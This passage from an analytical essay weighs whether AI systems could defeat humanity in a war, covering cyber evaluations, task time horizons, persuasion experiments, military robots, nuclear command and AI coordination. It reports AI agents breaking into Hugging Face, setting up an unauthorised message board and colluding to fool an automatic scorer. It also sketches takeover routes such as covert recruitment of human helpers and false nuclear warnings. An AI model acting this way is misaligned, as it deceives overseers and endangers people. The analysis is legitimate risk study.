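Many of these routes begin with a break-in, and AI has become much better at those. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers ten attempts by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding three times and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

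A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on the computers that control industrial equipment. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The simulations were easier than real attacks on well-protected targets. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. Nobody defended the network, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. Alarms matter a great deal for an attacker that relies on repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the first failure alerted the defenders, they might fix the weakness or disconnect the network before the second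 attempt. AISI has said it will build simulations with active defenders, but it still had none in July 2026.

The security company Irregular and OpenAI have since run a more realistic test, using current software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

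Irregular tested evasion separately. Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%, so evasion barely improved, while the ability to break in improved sharply. An AI building up its strength in secret would need both abilities.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article, describes efforts to do this across the public sector. In a war between humans and machines, though, the defenders would have to trust AI systems not to side with the attacker, and Karnofsky's argument assumes they would side with it.

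### Carrying out long plans

Taking over one network might be a single step in a war plan that lasted months. METR measures progress on longer work mainly by time horizon. It estimates how long each task in a collection would take a skilled person, then has AI models attempt the tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task much faster.

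*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The problem got worse with Mythos Preview, for which METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

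METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

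The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they can't do this for a war strategy, whose quality may become clear only after someone tries it.

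The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks time horizons exaggerate even what AI can do in software research. He uses figures from AI companies on how their own staff use AI. Models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes in Google's data, or 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's earlier tasks, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours.

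Part of the gap arises because METR bases its human times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the work well might be up to ten times faster. Naam's figures are probably the better guide to a war, because war would be messier than office work. But an AI planning a war could choose its methods, and it might avoid the work it does badly.

A 50% success rate is also much less impressive when tasks depend on one another. A plan with ten consecutive stages, each with a 50% chance of success and no way to recover from failure, would work about once in a thousand tries. Better models would improve those odds, as would the ability to notice and correct mistakes before they ruined the plan.

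### Winning people over

An AI without a body would need people to rent buildings, sign contracts and move equipment, at least at first. The best evidence on whether it could persuade them is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which is based on four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and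 the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. This let the AI make about 37 factual claims per conversation. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

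The AI was also good at getting people to act. Participants in the last experiment could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

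Giving away part of £1 is also very different from helping an enemy of humanity. Karnofsky's AI would need accomplices who took serious risks and kept quiet for months, and the experiments didn't test whether people would do that. But the AI wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If it talked to a million people and only one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 accomplices. Some of the others might report it, but it could reduce that risk by hiding its goals, so that its helpers believed they were working for an ordinary company. Participants in the experiments weren't told whether they were talking to an AI either.

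### Winning by means nobody foresees

Karnofsky describes a war that humans can at least understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would lose to a superintelligence in ways they couldn't predict. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the path to it. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will beat a human opponent, but the opponent can't predict which moves it will make, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish.

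Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine Aztecs who see Spanish ships arrive. The Aztecs might suspect that the strangers have better weapons, but they probably wouldn't guess that a stick could kill a man from far away. Guns were always possible under the laws of nature, but the Aztecs didn't know enough to expect them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could surprise people most where human understanding is poorest, for example in biology or the workings of the mind. They tell a story in which an AI steals its own weights, earns money and engineers a virus, but they expect a real superintelligence to find a better strategy.

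The argument that a superintelligence could win in ways humans can't foresee answers critics who demand to know exactly how it would win, since humans could prepare for any plan they can describe. But it doesn't show how large an advantage in intelligence would be enough. A chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and even the best one can lose to a strong human if it has to play without its queen. Guns alone didn't defeat the Aztecs either. The Spanish had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. A superintelligence that began with no army, money or allies might need a good deal of time to overcome these disadvantages.

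### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but accumulated knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. On this view, AI also makes the humans who use it more powerful, and an AI can be extremely intelligent without being able to do much. Its power depends largely on the tools and access people give it, so Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to concentrate on limiting those.

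Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can do much better than humans at many of the tasks that matter, and they consider chess an exception. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The fundraising experiment comes close to testing the second prediction, and the AI clearly beat professionals. But the sacrifice was so small that Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say the prediction still holds.

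Intelligence is one of the main ways to get power. Humans invented their own technology, and chimpanzees invented nothing comparable in the same time. It took humans many thousands of years, partly because each generation had to learn everything again, whereas an AI could give each discovery to millions of copies almost at once. An AI also doesn't have to start with nothing, because companies give AI agents access to money, email and computer systems to make them more useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also gained access that nobody had meant to give them.

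Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a break-in of a few days does not amount to lasting power, and that people tend to tighten security after an attack. Their distinction seriously weakens the idea that a superintelligence would win as soon as it existed. It is much less reassuring about a period of several years in which the AI kept gaining access and people kept finding it useful. An AI that had to acquire money, machines and allies from scratch would risk discovery each time it tried. If people had already put it in charge of their factories and weapons, it could avoid most of those risks.

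## Who holds the weapons?

People still load, aim, launch and repair almost every weapon in the world. An AI that broke into a military network in 2026 might read its plans or shut down its computers, but it would find few weapons that could fight without a crew. This reliance on crews protects humanity even from a very capable AI, for as long as it lasts. The last column of the table below is therefore more important than the counts.

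| Force | Latest count | Date | What software could operate without people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active soldiers | about 27 million, including paramilitary forces | 2020 | Nothing |
| Nuclear warheads | 12,187, of which 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert | January 2026 | Guidance after launch; no state admits to automating the launch decision |
| Industrial robots in service | about 5 million | 2025 | Most movements, but only at a fixed workplace |
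| Humanoid robots shipped | 19,100 to more than 30,000 | first half of 2026 | Walking and simple tasks, usually for short periods |
| Military drones produced per year | about 2.2 million in Ukraine alone; no reliable world total | 2024 | Parts of the flight and sometimes the final attack, rarely the whole mission |

The number of soldiers comes from the World Bank and predates the full-scale war that enlarged the Russian and Ukrainian armies. The number of drones comes from Ukrainian officials, who have since announced much higher targets.

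States had 4,012 nuclear warheads with their missiles and aircraft in January 2026 and kept most of the others in storage, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual estimate, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). People would have to fetch and mount the stored warheads, and bombers need people to fly them. Even an AI that somehow controlled every launch computer could therefore fire less than a third of the world's warheads.

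Industrial robots are far more numerous than humanoids, but they would make poor soldiers. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 59% in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. A typical one is an arm, bolted in place, that welds or lifts. An intruder could make it ruin products or injure people nearby. It could also help build weapons if someone kept it supplied with parts.

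Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, as The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Even the highest figure amounts to about one new humanoid for every 900 soldiers.

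Most of these robots do nothing that resembles fighting. Entertainment, education, research and data collection took more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint figures in Yang (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, perhaps because it counts robots hired out to dance as commercial. DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports that carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten, and cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million shipments by 2030. That would make one year's shipments equal to about one humanoid for every 23 soldiers.

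### Drones and robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of what unmanned machines can do in combat. They cause about 80% of Russian casualties there, according to Verkkouutiset's *Robotit eivät vuoda verta* (2026), a Finnish news article. Outsiders can't verify the figure, and it doesn't mean that software did 80% of the killing. Military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in October 2025 that people remotely controlled most of the drones on the front, and that those drones didn't cooperate with one another in any real way.

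Most of them fly, but Ukraine has also begun to use ground robots in large numbers. These are small remote-controlled vehicles on wheels or tracks that carry supplies, wounded soldiers, explosives or guns. Verkkouutiset reports that about 15,000 had reached 167 Ukrainian units since the start of 2025, and the government planned to deliver 25,000 more in early 2026.

Far fewer are probably in working order on any given day. Most last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*. But *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) repeats a Ukrainian corps' claim that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a fresh charge every two days.

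Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026. By August the monthly number had passed 25,000, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, an article from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media. Deccan Herald describes the March missions as armed, but Verkkouutiset describes them as supply runs and evacuations. The second description is more plausible because defence ministry data, cited in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), show nearly 168,000 supply missions since the army began logging them in its battlefield software.

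Attacks by machines alone are much rarer. According to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, the Institute for the Study of War, a US group that follows the fighting, recorded the first in December 2024. Ukrainian units attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground vehicles carrying machine guns, and sent no infantry.

In the summer of 2025, also in the Kharkiv region, machines captured a position and took prisoners. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the operation, told Kottasová and colleagues that it was the first of its kind and that his side didn't fire a single shot. But the video, as Deccan Herald describes it, shows an aerial drone dropping a bomb and a robot driving in and blowing itself up while other robots stayed nearby. Somebody in the trench then held up a piece of cardboard with an offer to surrender, and two Russian soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian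 lines.

Ukraine used robots on a larger scale in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the north of the Donetsk region that ended in October 2026. Heavy drones dropped off ground robots packed with explosives more than 10 km behind Russian lines, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. Other robots went ahead of the troops to scout, attack and clear routes, while Ukrainian jammers kept Russian reconnaissance drones from observing the operation. The corps' commander claimed to have recaptured 277 square kilometres. Infantry moved in behind the machines, so the operation is better evidence of how robots can help an army than of what they can do alone.

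The largest reported attack by ground robots seems to have failed. In late October 2026, 28 of them reportedly advanced towards Russian positions. Eighteen each carried two single-shot grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were rolling bombs. Russian sources say Russian forces spotted the robots and destroyed them with aerial drones. Defence24 considers both the number and the outcome unconfirmed. In *Роботи замість піхоти*, the war correspondent David Axe (2026) treats the attack as confirmed and agrees that the Russians apparently stopped it from a distance. He adds that some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars, so Ukraine can afford to try again.

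### What the crews still do

All these attacks depended on people out of sight. An operator steers a ground robot through a low camera that shows little of the terrain, so the crew also watches images from a reconnaissance drone overhead. Other people load the weapons, charge the batteries, repair damage and decide where to send the machine next.

People also have to hold the ground that machines capture. After robots clear a trench, soldiers must move in to defend it, or at least to change the robots' batteries. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry.

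Zinkevych wants far more robots, but he also wants a human to make the final decision to attack. He doubts that AI could reliably tell a friend from an enemy. An AI at war with all of humanity might have less trouble telling them apart, because it would have few human allies to avoid attacking.

If an AI took over every ground robot in Ukraine, it could do terrible damage in the first hours, but within a day or two most of the robots would have flat batteries or no ammunition. Switching them off might do longer-lasting harm. LondonLovesBusiness reports that in some Ukrainian units, unmanned systems already do up to 80% of the work of supporting the infantry and carry out 90% of evacuations from the front. Without those machines, soldiers would have to go back to carrying supplies and casualties under fire.

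### Contests against human pilots

The war in Ukraine provides little evidence of how well AI fights without a pilot, because human pilots do most of the flying there. Engineers have tested AI without pilots in contests under controlled conditions.

The best known are the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2020. Eight teams entered AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot using a simulator and a virtual-reality headset. The AI won all five rounds. (Scharre told Science Focus the score was 15 to zero, but DARPA's result was 5–0.) Scharre was struck by the AI's split-second gunshots, which he said no human could make.

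The rules favored the AI. The aircraft could fight only with guns at close range, although most modern air combat involves missiles fired from much farther away. The simulation gave the AI its opponent's exact position, whereas a real fighter has to find the enemy with imperfect sensors. The AI also won many rounds by flying straight at the human and shooting as they passed, which pilots avoid in training because they might collide. The AI had no life to lose, an advantage it would keep in a real war.

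AI has flown real fighters since then. In September 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA had an AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but didn't have to take over. The flights show that an AI can manoeuvre safely near another fighter, but the organisers never announced who won, so the flights don't show whether it can beat one.

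In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E in simulated long-range combat. The AI manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the human pilot when to fire. The test was closer to how modern fighters fight, but it was a demonstration, and Saab published no score.

Drone races come closer to the war in Ukraine, since racing pilots use the same kind of small quadcopter and video goggles that many soldiers use. In a 2023 paper in Nature, researchers at the University of Zurich described Swift, an AI that raced three human champions over three laps of an indoor course with seven gates. The humans had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. It used only the camera, motion sensor and computer on the drone.

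Swift raced on a course it had trained for, in steady light and without wind. The human pilots could often carry on after a crash, but the researchers hadn't trained Swift to do that. Several of its ten defeats came from hitting a gate or the other drone.

An April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi was harder because the organisers provided the course and the drones. An AI drone from Delft University of Technology won the final against other AI drones and then beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout event. The drone had one forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 km/h.

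The results of both races weaken the idea that small drones will always need skilled pilots, although no one shot at the drones or hid from them. A fast quadcopter flown by software needs no radio link to a human once it is in the air, which would also make it harder to jam. At the Abu Dhabi event, people still charged the autonomous drone and carried it to the start.

### The battlefield singularity

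If machines react faster than people, a commander who insists on approving every shot may lose to one who doesn't. That pressure could lead humans to give machines control of their weapons before any AI has tried to take it, and bring about the "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

Militaries already let machines fire without a person approving each shot in one narrow area, air defence. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had air defences with an automatic mode. Once a person switches it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles without further approval, because a crew would be too slow. Scharre told Rodriguez that militaries have rarely used these modes in combat. Even so, Patriot air defence batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

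He imagines the same thing spreading along a whole front over several decades, with thousands of drones on each side. Software would change how armies give orders as much as how fast they shoot. If each leader directs ten people, a force of 10,000 soldiers needs 1,111 leaders in four layers, and orders have to pass down through all four layers, which a swarm could do without. Its human commanders would be more like football coaches on the sideline, able to change the general plan but too slow to affect any single move.

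Scharre's main fear is a "flash war", in which machines react to one another and cause fighting that nobody intended. Trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets this way. Stock exchanges can stop trading when this happens, but no equivalent body can stop two armies. He doesn't think most commanders want to give up control to machines, but they may feel they have to if an enemy does it first and gains from it, even if the enemy's machines often make bad decisions.

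Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think human control will fail earlier and less visibly, while a human is still formally in charge. They expect sensors and drones to require more decisions than people can make. Officers will fall behind and improvise. Some will approve recommendations in bundles without looking at each one, some will accept whatever the AI suggests, and some will change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them.

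One example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Another said 36,000 more targets were waiting. One officer spending 20 seconds on each could review them all in 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour working days. At ten minutes each, the review would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work. An army could hire more officers, but it would still be under strong pressure to keep each review to 20 seconds.

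The war in Ukraine gives some reason to doubt that speed will decide everything. Drones detect any force that gathers for an attack, and Scharre thinks this is one reason the front lines hardly move. Faster machines could end the stalemate, or they could make attacking even harder. If drones mostly help the defender, armies will be under less pressure to remove humans from their decisions.

### Whether software can run a war

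*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* raises a deeper objection, that war lacks the plentiful data, frequent chances to practise and legally enforced rules that help commercial AI succeed. Wars are rare, and each side works hard to mislead the other.

Its main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a largely automatic shield against Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. They also couldn't test the system in realistic conditions before it was needed. Most military software becomes reliable only because people repair it in the field. During the Vietnam War, for example, technicians scribbled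 debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A nuclear attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas was writing about software in which programmers had to spell out every rule. Modern AI learns from examples and copes better with situations its designers didn't foresee, though it can still fail badly when a situation differs from its training. His point about testing holds up better, because nobody can rehearse the first war between humans and machines either. An AI would have to fight it with plans it had never tried against a real opponent.

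The war in Ukraine weakens the claim that war provides too little data, at least for some tasks. It has lasted more than four years, and Ukraine trains AI models for its drones on recordings from real battles. These models could become very good at recognising a tank or following a moving car. It is less clear that they would learn to judge when to retreat or whether a surrender is genuine.

*War Is from Mars* also argues that machines that replace some workers make others more valuable. The car replaced the horse but created a need for roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Ukraine's robots have similarly created a need for operators, mechanics, programmers and people to charge batteries. Deccan Herald still calls manpower the most decisive factor in the war.

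In the last essay of their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that people who raise such objections mistake their wish to stay in charge for evidence that machines can't replace them. They would accept that AI can't outperform the best human commanders only if decades of honest attempts, costing perhaps trillions of dollars, had failed. This makes their view very hard to refute, and most of their confidence comes from the general pace of AI progress. Their argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because it holds even if AI is only faster than a human officer and no wiser.

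An army may depend on people to repair and supply its machines long after its officers have stopped making real decisions about targets. In a war between humans and machines, an AI might be able to turn such an army against its makers, but human mechanics could then refuse to keep the machines running.

### Who can launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are by far the most destructive weapons humans have. The United States and Russia own about 83% of the warheads in military stockpiles. SIPRI estimates that the United States has 3,700, Russia has 4,400, and China, in third place, has 620.

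In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and military officers then carry out the order. The president also decides in France, and the prime minister decides in Britain. In Russia the president decides, although the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to have their own communication briefcases. China gives the authority to its top political and military leadership.

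The closest thing to an automatic launch system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s and Russia reportedly still has. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker. By most accounts, those officers would still have to decide whether to launch.

The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Around 2023, Scharre told Science Focus that he had seen nothing similar from Russia or China. But in November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

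No inspector can check whether a state is keeping such a promise, and a state could keep it even while software shaped everything the decision-maker saw. Scharre is particularly worried about this influence of software. Armies can test a self-driving car by driving it, but they have no record of surprise nuclear attacks from which a warning system could learn. If an AI reported a 70% chance that an attack was coming, nobody would have a good way to check the number.

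In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer system called VRYAN to collect signs that the United States might be preparing to attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. Intelligence officers knew that their superiors would judge them by how much they reported, so they filled the system with worthless information.

In 1983 a different Soviet system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, so he didn't report the alert as an attack. It was a false alarm, and having a person in the decision helped only because he was willing to distrust the machine.

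Petrov's case also suggests how an AI might get nuclear weapons used without controlling any. It could feed false warnings to the people who did control them, to try to provoke one country into attacking another. This would be risky for an AI that needed power stations and data centres, since a nuclear war would destroy many of them and kill many of the people who run them.

### What would shift the balance

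Humans would have an enormous advantage in physical force if the war began in 2026. They have the soldiers, control the launch of nuclear weapons, and do the daily work that keeps drones and robots running. An AI of roughly human ability could break into military networks and briefly hijack some machines, but it would need a great many human helpers to fight a long campaign. A superintelligence might find another way to gain power, in which case comparing weapons would be a poor way to estimate its chances.

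The advantage depends on which jobs armies give to machines, not on who owns the machines, and some armies have strong reasons to hand over more. Axe reports that Ukraine lacks tens of thousands of trained infantry and struggles to fill its 150 front-line brigades. The commanders of its robot units hope to replace about a third of the infantry in 2026. Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to automate too, because their working-age populations are shrinking. They add that authoritarian rulers may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them.

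Cheap machines also help whoever has the smaller army. Gulf states have fired $4 million missiles at $50,000 drones, so one interceptor costs as much as 80 drones. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. A hostile AI with money but no army could gain the same advantage if it had somewhere to build the drones and someone to launch them.

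Software will probably take over steering and aiming first, because it already beats people at both in contests. Charging, loading and repair involve awkward physical work in mud and bad weather, and the humanoid robots that might one day do it still mostly perform in shows. Armies may therefore spend years with weapons that choose their own targets but still need people to maintain them. During that time, a hostile AI could do great harm with a sudden attack but might have trouble winning a long war.

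## Would humans and machines each fight as one side?

Adding up all the world's soldiers and warheads as one force assumes that humans would fight together, which they have never all done against any enemy. AI systems that different companies built for different customers might be no more united. Humans might be able to defeat divided machines one at a time or ally with some of them. An AI might also take advantage of divisions among humans by getting some of them to fight for it, so it might not need its own army.

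Unity matters most for AIs of roughly human ability, because they would rely on numbers. A single superintelligence would not need to coordinate with other machines, but it could still have rivals, and it could exploit divisions among humans.

### How AI systems could organise

Machines have no government, so they might never act together well enough to threaten a state. Goldstein replies that they could build something like a government in stages. AI workers might first go on strike together against a company that used them. They might then pool their money for research into making AI more capable, and vote on what to do next. Later they could fund a police force to protect AI systems from hostile humans and rogue AI agents. If the force grew until it could hold off a small state, it could also tax other AI systems. A very large corporation that served the interests of AI systems might become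 as powerful without these stages.

Some of the tools for organizing machines into one side already exist. AI systems could vote in online polls, keep common funds in cryptocurrency and punish rule-breakers with cyberattacks. But humans would notice the early stages of this organizing. A company whose AI workers went on strike could retrain them or switch to another model, which it can't do with human strikers. AI systems therefore seem likely to organize openly only if the law already protects them or companies depend on them too heavily to replace them.

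Goldstein also argues that machines could fight without a government. He notes that most wars are civil wars, and compares AI systems and humans to two ethnic groups in one country. If the AI systems did much of the work but had no rights, they would have a strong reason to rebel. Even poorly coordinated AI systems might disrupt the human government with a guerrilla campaign. States with weak political institutions are especially prone to civil war. If AI rebels won in one of these states, they might found an AI state, which could later go to war with human states.

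Guerrillas can do a lot of damage without agreeing on what they want. They would need much more agreement to take lasting control of a country, because somebody would have to rule it afterwards.

### Would copies of one model share a goal?

Copies of a model can come into conflict even if they have the same goals, as they probably do because they have the same weights. If each copy's goal is to get as much computing power as possible for itself, any two copies are rivals for the same chips. They have no reason to fight if their goal is for the same thing to happen in the world, regardless of which copy brings it about.

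Copies also receive different instructions and work in different settings. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that two agents are exact copies only if the model, the software around it and the instructions all match, which is rare in practice. They tested how well AI models cooperate when the models are similar but not identical.

The main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

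The calculation changes if the players think alike. If there is an 80% chance that the other player will make the same choice, cooperating earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more if that chance is above about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

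Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had happened by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its attempts at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. These figures are rough because each model made only ten attempts at each similarity level.

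The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about the common good. So similar AI systems might cooperate without any loyalty to their own kind. Such cooperation could be easy to disrupt. Some models cooperated less when the instructions described how different the players were instead of how similar, and two responded even to random similarity scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier experiments, likewise reports that extra information in the instructions easily influences how models play such games. Humans might use this to turn AI systems against each other, and an AI might use it to recruit other AI systems.

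Larger groups are also less likely to act unanimously. Suppose an agent has 99 partners, each with an independent 95% chance of making the same choice as it does. On average 94 of them will, but the chance that all 99 will is only about 0.6%. An open attack could go ahead without the other five, but any one of them could ruin a secret plan by warning the humans. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players.

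Copies that can't communicate also have trouble dividing up work. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games, telling each copy only that the other players ran the same model. In two-player games, many of the smaller models did well when both copies had to pick the same option, but several did very badly when the copies had to pick different ones, because two players that reason identically tend to make the same choice. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better at picking different options.

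In games for four or more agents with three options each, almost all the smaller models scored below the standard benchmark for players who can't coordinate. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two commercial models in these games because of the cost, so the best models may do better. If they don't, copies that lost contact during a war might all attack the same power station and leave the next one running.

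### Cooperation when agents can communicate

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could communicate, and they cooperated much better. Some 700 agents took part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the message board that the agents had set up without permission. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others split up their own and passed on the parts. The agents agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO so that they wouldn't disrupt one another's work.

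Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help other agents. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. About 95% of the agents ran the same model, but those running a different one also joined in.

This is more self-sacrifice than the prisoner's dilemma results would suggest. But the agents had a strong common interest, because many had impossible tasks and needed to fool the same automatic scorer. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. Some agents still quarrelled, and others impersonated each other until the group began to sign its messages cryptographically. Agents that ally to cheat on a test have little reason to stay together afterwards, but AI systems that all wanted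 to avoid being shut down would have a lasting reason to do so.

Evidence that AI systems form secret alliances unprompted is weaker. *Colosseum* (2026) tested groups of agents in which two had a private channel. In 58% of the models, the pair gained some advantage over the rest without being told to collude. When the pair was told to collude, the figure rose to 79%. But any gain above zero counted, so chance alone might have produced a figure of about 50% even if the channel made no difference.

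### Would other AIs defend humanity?

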